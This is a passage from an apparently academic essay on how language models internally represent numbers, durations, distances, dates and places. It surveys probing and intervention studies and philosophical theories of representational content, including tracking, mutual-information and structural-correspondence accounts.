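"Similar" is ambiguous, and 100 and 200 do look alike, so the team also tried a question in which only the value should matter. The model has to choose between test tubes with a chemical at 685 and 791 parts per million when the target is about 785. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of such cases, and in 47% when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o almost never did (0.02% and 0.41%).

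Marjieh and colleagues looked for the same mixture inside Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe to predict numerical distance, and its output correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance but also at 0.39 with string distance. This is weaker than the test-tube evidence, both because it comes from only one model and because the two distances are related anyway, since numbers with the same first digit are often close in value.

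### One value in two notations

If a state represents a number's value rather than its digits or characters, it should be similar for "570" and "5.7 × 10²". Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes on both notations at once, again to predict log₂ of the number. The best probe on Mistral-7B reached an R² above 0.998, with a typical error of about 2.3%.

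Yuchi and colleagues warn that the probes reach this high accuracy only because they are overfitted to very specific prompt formats. On numbers in real scientific papers, the R² fell to 0.51 and the typical error rose to about 19%. The probes also transferred poorly between notations. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals.

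The poor transfer matters for the claim about value because a model could store the size of decimals along one direction and the size of numbers in scientific notation along another, with each direction inactive when the other notation appears. A probe trained on both notations could then do very well by adding the two directions. The experiment therefore shows that one linear probe can recover the value from both notations, but the model may not have a common code for them.

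### Durations, distances and units

The numbers discussed so far have no units. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) also tested quantities with units. The study used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from one second to one year, and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. The main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Cacioli put each quantity into five sentences, such as "The number 47 is a quantity", and averaged the resulting states. Cacioli then measured the distances between the averages and compared them with those that linear and logarithmic scales would predict.

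The logarithmic scale fitted better than the linear scale in both models, all three domains and each of the 16 later layers. For numbers in Llama's best layers, it explained 83% to 88% of the variance in the distances, against 14% to 32% for the linear scale. For durations, a power law sometimes fitted even better than the logarithm. A later test on Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same pattern for numbers, though the fit was weaker. The number of digits had a separate effect, but a much smaller one than the logarithm.

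Despite this orderly geometry, the models often failed to compare the quantities correctly. On number questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger, Llama was right 78.5% of the time and Mistral 74.8%. They did no better than guessing on durations (47.9% and 47.1%) and distances (49.7% and 50.0%). Mistral also scored 50% on plain numerals, apparently because it chose its answer by position, so its failures are weak evidence about how it represents durations in particular. Llama's failure is more interesting because it got 99.9% of the plain numerals right.

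Cacioli's explanation is that the states depend on the unit as well as the amount. The states for equal amounts in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less similar than those for different amounts in the same unit. If the states represented duration alone, these two expressions should produce roughly the same state, just as a thermometer's column has the same height at 20 °C and 68 °F.

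But the test compared whole states, and a whole state also reflects the words in the expression. "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" could differ in most dimensions and still agree along one direction for duration. A good way to look for such a direction would be to train a probe on durations in several units and test it on a unit left out of training. Yuchi and colleagues didn't consider units either.

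Mixed units also make the logarithmic result for durations harder to interpret. People give short durations in seconds and long ones in days, so a state that only separated these words would already put short durations far from long ones. To address part of this problem, Cacioli's preregistration, a public plan filed before data collection, called for a repeat with all durations in seconds and all distances in metres if equal amounts in different units did not look alike. They did not, but Cacioli never ran the repeat, arguing that both models were already at chance and it would not have changed the study's overall verdict on behaviour. Without it, we can't tell whether Llama is unable to compare durations or only unable to convert between units.

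### Which states the models use

In Mistral-7B, Zhu and colleagues found a value that a probe can read but the model doesn't seem to use. In the sum 5678 + 1234, a probe at the digit 7 can read the number so far, 567. They replaced the state at that position with the state from the same position in a run where the first number was 9999. The model's answer became 6932, the correct answer to 5698 + 1234. The model took only the new digit from that position, as expected if it uses a digit code. If it had used the number so far, the answer should have changed much more.

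Other interventions suggest that the models use several of these codes, at least loosely. When Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's states along their probe's direction in layers 14 to 19, the model gave a larger answer in 73% of cases. Any larger answer counted as a success, and in one example the sum rose from 6,455 to 12,515. Levy and Geva moved one digit of a number to the opposite side of its circle, so that 375 should become 325. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, although about half of its answers were close. A comparable change along a linear direction produced the exact target less than 1% of the time. Štefánik and colleagues steered wrong answers towards the wave pattern for the right one, which corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors.

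Yuchi and colleagues found an especially large gap between the accuracy of probes and the accuracy of models' answers. When seven open models compared a decimal with a number in scientific notation, probes identified the larger number 93% to 99% of the time. The models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, and Mistral-7B nearly always chose the second number. Ordinary fine-tuning narrowed the gap by raising the models' average accuracy to 91.6%, and also rewarding them for states that a probe could classify raised it to 94.8%. This suggests that better internal comparisons help a model answer correctly, but not that the models used the probed states before fine-tuning.

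Cacioli tested where in the network the logarithmic geometry matters by shifting the states along a probe's direction for log-magnitude and measuring how this changed the model's choice between two numbers. In layer 5 of Llama, where the geometry was fairly weak, the shift had 4.07 times the effect of shifts in random directions. In layer 23, where the geometry was strongest, the ratio was 1.22. Cacioli concludes that the states with the strongest logarithmic geometry are not the ones the model uses to compare numbers.

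The evidence for this is thin. The study is a single-author preprint, and even in layer 5 the average shift in probability was only 2.8 percentage points. The effect for layer 23 is 0.011 in the text but 0.001 in a table. In Mistral the two ratios were much closer, at 2.85 and 2.29. A more basic problem is that the probe had 4,096 weights to fit 26 values, so it fitted perfectly in every layer, as would countless other directions. Cacioli checked that the main axis of variation among the numbers also followed log-magnitude, which helps but doesn't show which direction is the right one. The late layers might also use magnitude in a way that shifting a single direction can't reveal.

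The difference between layers may also have a simple explanation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced states in Mistral-7B, changes at a number's own tokens strongly affected the sum in layers before 14. After layer 20, only changes at the last token of the prompt did. By then the model has apparently extracted the relevant information from the number's tokens, so the state there could keep its neat geometry even though the rest of the network no longer uses it.

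### Where the findings agree and conflict

Most of the four readings can be true of the same state. Suppose that an invented network represents a number *x* by five activations:

$$\big(\log x,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{100}\big)$$

A linear probe can read the logarithm from the first activation. A circular probe can read the last digit from the next two and, with rounding, the tens digit from the final pair. The distances between 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 are exactly logarithmic because the four wave activations are the same for all of them. A researcher who tested only round numbers like these would miss the waves. Some real models combine size and periodicity in a similar way, in the helix they use for addition.

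A good logarithmic fit on the 26 numbers in Cacioli's study is no evidence against a periodic code. All but one of the 16 numbers above 10 end in zero, which makes a cycle in the last digit very hard to detect. Cacioli planned to test for periodic codes only if the linear, logarithmic and power-law scales all fitted badly, with an R² below 0.20 in most layers. That never happened, so Cacioli did not run the test.

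Cacioli also tries to reconcile two results that barely conflict. AlQuabeh and colleagues found logarithmic spacing, while Zhu and colleagues reported a linear result, but with probes that predicted logarithms. Wave probes are better at identifying exact numbers, but a state can have both a wave code for the exact number and a direction for its approximate size. Kadlčík and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the success of their wave probe contradicts a linear encoding.

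Studies disagree about how compressed the spacing is. Cacioli finds almost purely logarithmic distances in every model tested, while the PCA results of AlQuabeh and colleagues range from compression much stronger than logarithmic in Pythia and GPT-2 to somewhat weaker in Llama-3.2-1B. The two studies used different models, prompts and token positions, so either pattern might depend on the set-up. As with the thermometer column, the spacing is a property of the vehicle, so a logarithmic code doesn't by itself show that the model represents only ratios.

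The claim that wave codes are universal conflicts with results from OLMo 2 32B, which does arithmetic very well with number vectors that don't fit the pattern. It is also unclear how far any of these codes extend beyond the prompts in which researchers found them. Wave probes that Štefánik and colleagues trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text, whereas probes trained on ordinary text worked on both. Zhu and colleagues, AlQuabeh and colleagues, and Levy and Geva trained or fitted their main probes on artificial prompts or bare numerals.

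## Content as what a state tracks

Probes detect correlations between a network's states and a quantity. On a tracking account, a state gets its content from a correlation of the right kind. Specifying that kind is difficult because every state correlates with many things.

A hypothetical feature in a language model is active 90% of the time when the numeral "1066" names a year and 30% of the time when it has another use, as in "1066 kilometres". The two kinds of use are equally common, and the feature is inactive when the numeral is absent. It might represent the numeral, the number or the year in which the Normans conquered England.

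### From certainty to the best match

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the tracking idea an exact form in 1981. As Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, summarise it, a state *R* carries the information that *S* if, given certain background conditions,

$$P(S \mid R) = 1,$$

while *S* would not be certain from those conditions alone. So Ryder's alcohol column at 3.5 centimetres carries the information that the air is at 10 °C only if nothing else, such as a leak on a warmer day, could bring it to that height.

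If content required *R* to guarantee *S*, no state could be wrong, because *R* would never occur without *S*. Dretske therefore required certainty only during a learning period, after which errors become possible. Artiga and Sebastián object that the same difficulties seem to return within the learning period. A language model has a distinct learning period, but its training text would contain phrases like "1066 kilometres", where the number is not a year, so the feature was probably never a certain sign of the year.

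Later theories replaced certainty with a comparison of probabilities. Usher (2001) argued in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* that a concept represents the class of things that is more likely than any other to produce it, provided the concept is also a better sign of that class than any other state is. On this view, the concept still represents that class when something else causes it.

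The requirement on causes favours the year, because the feature is active on 90% of mentions of the year but only 60% of all occurrences of the numeral. On this theory, its response to "1066 kilometres" is therefore a mistake. The requirement on states is harder to accept because, as Artiga and Sebastián point out, it prevents two states from representing the same thing. In a transformer, where the residual stream carries the same information through many layers, only the most reliable copy would have the content.

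Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, compares whole variables instead of single events. On this theory, a state's content is the item that shares the most *mutual information* with it. Neuroscientists supposedly already assume this when they look for the stimulus a neuron prefers. Heemskerk considers only candidates that could matter for the state's role in the larger system, so the theory isn't purely informational.

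### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines it as

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Here *H*(*X*) is the entropy of *X*, the average surprise at learning its value, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows *Y*. Both are in bits. A variable with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one whose value is certain has an entropy of 0.

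Suppose that a network reads four equally likely lines and that one of its states is either low or high:

| Line | Characters | Tokens | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | low |
| B | 10 | 3 | low |
| C | 20 | 3 | high |
| D | 20 | 4 | high |

The state is either low or high and has an entropy of 1 bit. The number of characters determines the state, so their mutual information is 1 bit. The number of tokens determines the state only when there are 2 or 4 tokens. Half the time there are 3, and low and high are then equally likely, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bit. The mutual information between the state and the number of tokens is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bit. Both quantities correlate with the state, but the number of characters shares more information with it.

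This selects a kind of quantity but not a value. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, suggest also determining which value each state makes more probable, and by what factor. The low state raises the probability of 10 characters from 0.5 to 1 and lowers that of 20 characters to 0, so it represents 10 characters.

Even choosing characters over other variables requires an extra rule. The pair of character and token counts also shares 1 bit with the state, because it determines the state just as well, and adding detail to a variable never lowers the mutual information. Heemskerk leaves open whether a combination of items would always share more information with a state than any single item, but in this example they share the same amount. One way to break the tie is to prefer the variable about which the state leaves the least uncertainty. This favors characters, because the low state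 determines the number of characters but the line could still have two or three tokens.

### Why relabelling changes nothing

The state also shares 1 bit with the logarithm of the character count, which is 1 for the short lines and about 1.3 for the long ones. To see why, we can write the same definition as a sum over all pairs of values:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

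The values *x* and *y* affect this sum only through their probabilities. If a function *f* assigns a distinct number to each value of *X*, then *f*(*X*) equals *f*(*x*) exactly when *X* equals *x*. Replacing *X* with *f*(*X*) therefore leaves every probability, and so the sum, unchanged.

Mutual information stays the same when a quantity's values are relabelled one-to-one, as when metres are changed to feet or a number to its logarithm. It stays the same even if someone relabels 10 characters as "7" and 20 characters as "2", which reverses their order. Because mutual information treats every scale as nominal, with numbers that are only names, it can't fix a unit or a zero point, or even establish that order is part of the content. Measuring it also couldn't show whether Llama represents 1,000 or the logarithm of 1,000.

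A linear probe's R² distinguishes a count from its logarithm, but it is higher for whichever is more evenly spaced in activation space. Using R² to fix content would therefore make the represented scale depend on how the activations are spaced. A thermometer whose tube widened towards the top would still represent temperature, even though its degree marks would be unevenly spaced. R² also doesn't determine the unit, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit probes showed.

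If every line has a width of 30, the state also shares 1 bit of information with the number of characters remaining, because 10 characters always leave 20 and 20 always leave 10. If the width is instead 30 or 40 with equal chance, independently of the text, then 30 characters remaining means the state is low, and 10 means it is high. But 20 remaining could mean 10 characters in a line of width 30 or 20 characters in a line of width 40. This happens half the time, so the state shares only 0.5 bit with the number of characters remaining, while it still shares 1 bit with the character count.

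T-Tech's experiment used a single line width, which left the same ambiguity. Different data could resolve it, but no data could separate a count from its logarithm, because one never changes without the other.

The answer also depends on which texts we include. Among texts that contain "1066", the invented feature shares about 0.30 bit with whether the numeral names a year. It shares nothing with whether the numeral is present, because that never varies. In a corpus where 2% of the passages contain "1066", half of them as a year, the feature shares about 0.06 bit with the presence of the year and 0.07 bit with the presence of the numeral. The favoured content changes from the year to the numeral, although nothing in the network has changed. Artiga and Sebastián raise a similar objection to theories of animal representation, which apparently imply that killing some bees could change what a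 frog's state represents.

### Error and the disjunction problem

The best-known objection to tracking accounts is Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. In Roche and Sober's example, dogs and distant foxes both cause a certain state. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and is wrong when a fox causes it. But the state correlates even better with the disjunction "dog or distant fox", and if that is its content, it is never wrong.

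When the feature for "1066" is active, there is a 75% probability that the text mentions the year, and a 100% probability that it uses the numeral either for the year or for something else. If a state represented whatever it makes most probable, it would always have the broader content. Usher's theory can avoid this result because it also takes into account how reliably each candidate produces the state, and a disjunction can produce the state less reliably than one of its parts does.

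*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies Fodor's problem to neural networks and concludes that covariance alone can't determine which of a state's many correlates is its content. Haiku's confusion over "@@" is an example of this problem for a magnitude. In ordinary prose, "characters since the last newline" and "characters since the last newline or '@@'" are always equal. If the data also include git diffs, the second description probably shares more information with the state, so a tracking account would favour it and imply that Haiku doesn't miscount.

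Fodor's own solution is *asymmetric dependence*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*. On this account, the dog state represents dogs because foxes cause it only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, distant foxes would stop too, but dogs could go on causing it even if foxes never did.

Researchers could look for such a dependence in a network by retraining it without any mention of the year 1066. If the retrained model never developed a feature that responded to "1066 kilometres", that would suggest that the response to distances depends on the response to the year. But the same reasoning could imply that the feature represents the numeral rather than the year, because the year affects the feature only through the numeral, and the numeral would activate the feature even if people had always used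 it for something else.

Frequent errors are harder to explain than occasional ones. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks like a bee, so predators avoid both. Artiga and Sebastián imagine that 40% of the insects are bees and 60% are droneflies, and that either kind triggers a predator's state 60% of the time. Most activations are then responses to droneflies, and both insects are equally likely to trigger the state. But the predator's avoidance makes sense only if the state represents bees or danger. One response is that selection history fixes the content, so the state represents whatever made avoidance useful in the past. Usher argues in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* that statistical relations can account for misrepresentation without appealing to selection history.

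### Near and distant causes

A dog causes a pattern on the retina, which causes a state in the brain. A theory of content has to explain why the state represents the dog and not the retinal pattern, which Roche and Sober call the *distality problem*. If the dog affects the state only through the retinal pattern, the state can't share more information with the dog than with the pattern, a result known as the data processing inequality.

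Roche and Sober tested eight basic probabilistic theories, two of which turned out to be equivalent, and 240 combinations of them. Some solved the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none solved both. Their theory based on mutual information did not solve the distality problem. They did find one measure of confirmation that passed both tests, but it compares the squares of probabilities for no obvious reason and failed a stricter version of the disjunction problem.

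The tests were easy to pass, since a theory had to give the right answer on only one possible set of probabilities. The failures are therefore significant evidence against the theories that failed. But those theories use only probabilities and causal relations, so the failures don't count against a theory that also considers what a state is for.

Heemskerk replies that the inequality applies only to simple chains, in which each step depends only on the one before. Perception is almost certainly not like this, because the brain adds stored information along the way and sends signals from later stages back to earlier ones. This may be a good reply for brains, but it doesn't help with language models. After training, the weights are fixed and the text in the model's context determines its activations, so no internal state can share more information with the year 1066 than with the text. For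 the same reason, Haiku's count can't share more information with the number of characters than with the token lengths from which the model computes that count.

Eliasmith, who bases content on the highest statistical dependence, has a rule against such results. As Artiga and Sebastián report it, a state can't represent something if the system's own computations explain the dependence between them. In Haiku, this would rule out the stored token lengths and leave the characters as a candidate. Artiga and Sebastián object that the rule excludes too much, because some brain states do represent other brain states. It also fails to exclude causes outside the system, such as the light between a face and the eye, and in a language model it would similarly fail to exclude the input tokens.

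Another reply is that a distant cause can act through many different nearer ones. For example, a feature might respond to "1066", "MLXVI" and "the year of the Battle of Hastings". When it is active, the text is more likely to be about that year than to contain any particular one of these expressions. Roche and Sober, answering a similar suggestion about retinal patterns, point out that the distant cause may still be no more probable than the disjunction of all the nearer ones. The feature could then represent "one of these expressions", so the solution to the distality problem brings back the disjunction problem.

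### Whether numbers can be causes

Numbers raise a further difficulty for causal theories, because the number 1066 has no location and no effects. This matters less for a character count, because the fact that a line has 42 characters does affect Haiku, since a longer line would have produced a different state. Lengths and durations are at least as good candidates for causes, and the philosopher Christopher Peacocke defends a realism on which magnitudes themselves figure in causal explanations.

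In the problem "1066 + 5", however, there is no collection of 1,066 things and no length to measure. The only obvious cause of the network's state is the numeral. A purely statistical theory can avoid the question of causes by treating the number mentioned in the text as a variable. But in ordinary decimal notation, each whole number has one numeral and each numeral stands for one number, so a state carries exactly as much information about the number as about the numeral.

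Other notations help to separate the number from the expression. If a state is the same for "1066", "MLXVI" and "one thousand and sixty-six", it determines the number but not the expression. The rule that selects the variable the state leaves least uncertain would then select the number. Mutual information alone would still be equal for both, because the expression determines the state too. The probes of Yuchi and colleagues transferred poorly between decimals and scientific notation, so it isn't clear that real models have states like this.

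### Models that have only read text

Many language models learn from text alone, so one might doubt that their states track anything else. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses a thought experiment by Bender and Koller. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, and eventually cuts off one speaker and answers the other itself. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the signal to one. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't understand the messages, and that the same is true of language models trained only on text.

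Their conclusion is about understanding, but Williams notes that a similar challenge arises for internal representations. That challenge has little force against a character count. The octopus could easily learn how long the messages are, because their length is a property of the signals it receives. Haiku likewise counts characters in the text it reads, even though it receives that text as tokens. But if the octopus argument is right, the feature for "1066" can represent the numeral but not the year.

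One reply is that the feature could be connected to the world indirectly, by correlating with a word that correlates with things in the world. But, as Williams says, people often use words when the things they refer to are absent, past or fictional. Almost everyone who writes "1066" does so in some other year, so any correlation has to be with what the writer is describing. Texts that contain "1066" tend to be about events of that year, and a long causal chain of chronicles and history books connects those events to the texts.

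Mandelkern and Linzen develop this idea in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, drawing on philosophers who hold that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and on the community that uses it. People can refer to a historical figure even if most of what they believe about that person is false, because they learned the name from others. The words in a model's training text have such histories too, so the model's words might refer in the same way. This could even settle which calendar a model's "1066" belongs to, which mutual information leaves open. English speakers use "1066" with a calendar that has a particular starting point, whereas the Thai calendar numbers the same year 1609.

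Still, the reply is about words, and an internal state is not a word in a public language. A printer can print "1066", and readers will take it to refer to the year, but nothing inside the printer has to represent that year. Even if the model's output refers to the year 1066, the feature that helped produce it might represent only the numeral.

Coelho Mollo and Millière address internal states directly in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish several senses of "grounding" and argue that the important one is whether a state is about something in the world. In their view, this requires a suitable causal and historical relation to the world, for which a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. Training on human feedback may provide such a relation, because people can reward answers for being true. If the feature for "1066" developed its role because it helped the model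 date events correctly, that would be a reason to say it represents the year, but the reason would depend on the feature's function as well as on what it tracks.

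## Content as a match of structure

On a structural account, content depends on the relations among many states, whereas on a tracking account it depends on what a single state covaries with. Williams notes that some authors see structural accounts as an answer to the octopus argument, because a network that has only read text might still have states arranged like the cities on a map.

### Relations that match

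Suppose that *V* is a set of vehicles with a relation *R* among them, and *W* is a set of things in the world with a relation *S*. A structural correspondence is a function *f* from *V* to *W* such that, for any two vehicles,

$$R(v_1, v_2) \iff S\big(f(v_1), f(v_2)\big).$$

For the thermometer, *R* is "taller than", *S* is "hotter than", and *f* assigns a temperature to each height. The two relations don't have to resemble each other, as long as they hold in the same pattern.

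If *f* also pairs vehicles and things one to one, it is an isomorphism. Without that requirement it is a homomorphism, which suits neural networks better. In the invented network whose probe was *T* = 4*h*₁ + 2*h*₂ + 2, the vectors (4, 4) and (5, 2) both give 26 °C, which an isomorphism would not allow. Mallory used to favour a form of isomorphism but, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, agrees with Maley that two vehicles may have the same content.

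The standard example from neuroscience is a rat's place cells, each of which fires most when the rat is at a particular location. Williams explains that cells for adjacent places tend to have strong excitatory connections, so they are often active together. Stronger connections therefore correspond to nearer places. According to several models of route planning, the brain can run this network "offline" and use the connections to find the shortest route to a goal.

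The closest idea for magnitudes is what Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, calls the mirroring conception of analog representation, on which a vehicle is analog if it changes in step with the magnitude it represents. The vehicle doesn't have to change continuously; a clock hand that moves in small jumps still mirrors the time of day.

Beck uses this idea to explain Weber's Law, a common pattern in perception. How easily people can tell two lines apart depends on the ratio of their lengths, so lines of 4 and 5 inches are about as easy to distinguish as lines of 40 and 50. Suppose that a 40-inch line usually makes certain neurons fire 40 times per second, but sometimes 39 or 41 times. The brain will then tend to confuse it with lines of nearly the same length. If the brain instead stored 40 as the binary number 101000, one wrong digit could turn it into 32 (100000),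 while turning it into 39 (100111) would take four. Beck grants that a digital code could also produce Weber's Law, but only with noise tailored to that purpose.

The same reasoning applies to arithmetic mistakes. The single-digit errors that Llama 3 8B makes in long additions suggest that the vehicle doesn't mirror a number's size. But errors are weaker evidence of how the vehicle spaces its values because, as Beck notes, Weber's Law can result from either a linear code whose noise grows with magnitude or a logarithmic code with constant noise.

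Maley holds that analog and structural representation are the same. Mallory disagrees, because structural representation also requires a computation that acts on the relations between vehicles. An attention head performs such a computation when it takes the dot product of two vectors, as Haiku's boundary heads do with the character count and the line width.

### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

The best-known evidence for a structural correspondence in language models comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), in which Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2. They collected the names of almost 40,000 places and about 37,500 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. Four smaller datasets covered places in the United States, places in New York City, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of newspaper headlines.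 They ran each name, title or headline through the model and trained linear probes on the residual stream at its last token to predict the coordinates or the date.

Probes trained on the 70-billion-parameter model and tested on names left out of their training reached an R² of 0.91 for places worldwide and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places in New York. Probes with a hidden layer did little better. Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the network and then levelled off.

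Gurnee and Tegmark realised that a probe could produce a map that the model doesn't have. If the model had only a separate feature for each country, a probe could weight each feature by the country's coordinates and put every place at the centre of its country. To test this, they trained probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country's places. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to a place's true location than its own predicted location was, so random guesses would score 0.5. Leaving out a country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16 in the largest model.

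The probes placed countries left out of their training data in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model had learned the geographic layout and that the probes had memorised how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that features for regions larger or smaller than a country could produce the same result.

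They also looked for signs that the model uses these states. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they held one neuron's activation at various values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous song, film or book was written. This changed the predicted decade in all three cases.

Later work supports the claim that language models contain information about time and space. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) found feature manifolds for both in Llama-2-7b, using some of the same data. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found both kinds of information in the final outputs of embedding models, although longitude seemed to be encoded non-linearly.

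The main dispute is about how much the probes' accuracy shows. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. A name's vector is simply the average of its words' vectors. Barenholtz also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which can distinguish two towns with the same name. These are the results for places and people that have an article vector:

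| Vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Simple averages of word vectors account for about half the variance, and the article vectors nearly match Llama-2 on years of death. Barenholtz points out that the article vectors have an unfair advantage, because each name's identity is already settled and they were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the datasets.

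Llama-2 does better than the word averages mostly because it puts more places in the right country and more people in the right century. Knowing only each person's century would give an R² of almost exactly 1, because the dates span nearly three thousand years. Within a century, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true years was only 0.12. Within a country, the correlation was 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude, though a probe trained after removing all information about countries reached about 0.55. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every set of vectors did worse than always guessing the continent's average coordinates.

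So there is a structural correspondence in Llama-2, but it is coarse. As far as these probes show, the model's representations place Dante before Carl Sagan but barely capture the order of two people who died in the same century.

### Newman's objection

Structural correspondences are easy to find. Williams traces this worry back to at least 1928, when the mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised it against Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. For example, four internal states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, can be paired one-to-one with the dates 1066, 1215, 1492 and 1789 in 24 ways. One of these pairs *a* with 1492, *b* with 1066, *c* with 1789 and *d* with 1215. We can then define one state as coming before another whenever its date is earlier. This puts the states in the order *b*, *d*, *a*, *c*, so the pairing preserves order. The same method works for the other 23 pairings. If any correspondence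 were enough for content, each state would represent all four dates.

Newman's objection has force even if we require the relation to exist in the network independently of the dates, and consider only linear probes. If the relation is "has a higher activation than", and the four activations differ, then only one of the 24 pairings preserves order. But an activation space contains many such relations, one for each direction. Four points on a line have only two orders, forwards and backwards. Four points in a plane usually have 12, depending on the direction along which we compare them. In three dimensions, all 24 orders occur unless the points lie in one plane. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so we can usually get any order by choosing a suitable direction.

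Testing a probe on new names guards well against picking a direction merely because it fits the training names. If Gurnee and Tegmark had picked theirs that way, there would have been no reason to expect it to fit thousands of other names. But the test doesn't show that the network responds to the relation. In an example that Williams takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to match some ordering in the environment. The shades still don't represent anything, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

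### Length, duration and mass

Even if we find one relation that the network responds to, magnitudes raise a further problem. Beck, following Peacocke, describes distance and duration as having a ratio structure, in which ratios of amounts are meaningful. Mass has this structure too. Suppose a state's activation is a positive number *x*. We could map *x* to *x* metres, *x* seconds or *x* kilograms, and each mapping would preserve order, sums and ratios. If a match of structure were enough to fix content, an activation of 3 would represent a length, a duration and a mass all at once.

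Structure also doesn't determine the value represented. Mapping an activation of *x* to 2*x* metres preserves ratios as well as mapping it to *x* metres, so an activation of 3 could represent 3 metres or 6 metres. These are different lengths, not the same length in two units. The structure determines only that an activation of 6 represents twice as much as an activation of 3. A count with known limits avoids this problem, because there is only one way to match 150 states in order with the counts from 1 to 150. But the same states also match widths from 1 to 150 columns, so the structure doesn't determine whether they represent counts or widths.

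A richer structure can narrow the options. France's cities and rivers have an irregular arrangement, so a detailed map of France fits France much better than it fits other countries. This may be part of why maps make structural accounts seem so plausible. A single magnitude has no such irregularities. Relations between several magnitudes might help, since three states that always obey

$$\text{distance} = \text{speed} \times \text{time}$$

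can't represent just any three quantities. But mass = density × volume has the same form. Even if we knew that the states represented distance, speed and time, we could swap speed and time without changing the equation.

The simplest solution is to let something other than structure fix which kind of quantity is represented. Beck attributes to Maley an account of analog representation on which one quantity represents another when the two covary in the right way. A firing rate would then represent length because it rises and falls with length, while structure would determine the scale. This is sensible, but it brings back the problems of tracking accounts, including whether a model trained only on text tracks anything beyond text.

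### A match with the world or with text

Williams argues that a correspondence grounds content only if the system exploits it, a condition he takes from Shea's theory of representation. This requires that later processing respond to the relations among the vehicles, and that the system's success depend on how well those relations match the things represented. The colours of neurons fail the first requirement because later processing doesn't respond to them. In another of his examples, activity in a frog's brain happens to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. This match fails the second requirement because it doesn't help the frog do anything.

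A more serious possibility than coincidence is that a language model's states match patterns in how people use words, and those patterns match the world. The match between the model and the world would then be a by-product of the model's match with word use.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, provide strong evidence that text contains such patterns. They measured how often pairs of words occur near each other in Wikipedia. For two months, this depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In general, they model the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together as

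$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C\big(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j)\big),$$

where *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are the frequencies of the individual words, *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are their positions in time or space, and *C* is a function of the distance between those positions. For months and years, *C* falls roughly exponentially with distance.

Karkada and colleagues prove that simple word-embedding models trained on such co-occurrence statistics arrange the words along sine and cosine waves. The months form a circle, and the years form an open curve. A linear probe can then recover a year by adding up the waves, and does so more precisely when it includes higher-frequency waves. The internal states of large language models form similar shapes. A network could therefore acquire a timeline just from how often words occur together.

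Williams replies that a match with the world could still contribute to a text-only model's success. If a model is trained only to predict the next token, success means producing probable text, but a state that matches real geography might help it do so. For example, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, the model could start from the correct capital and then adjust its answer.

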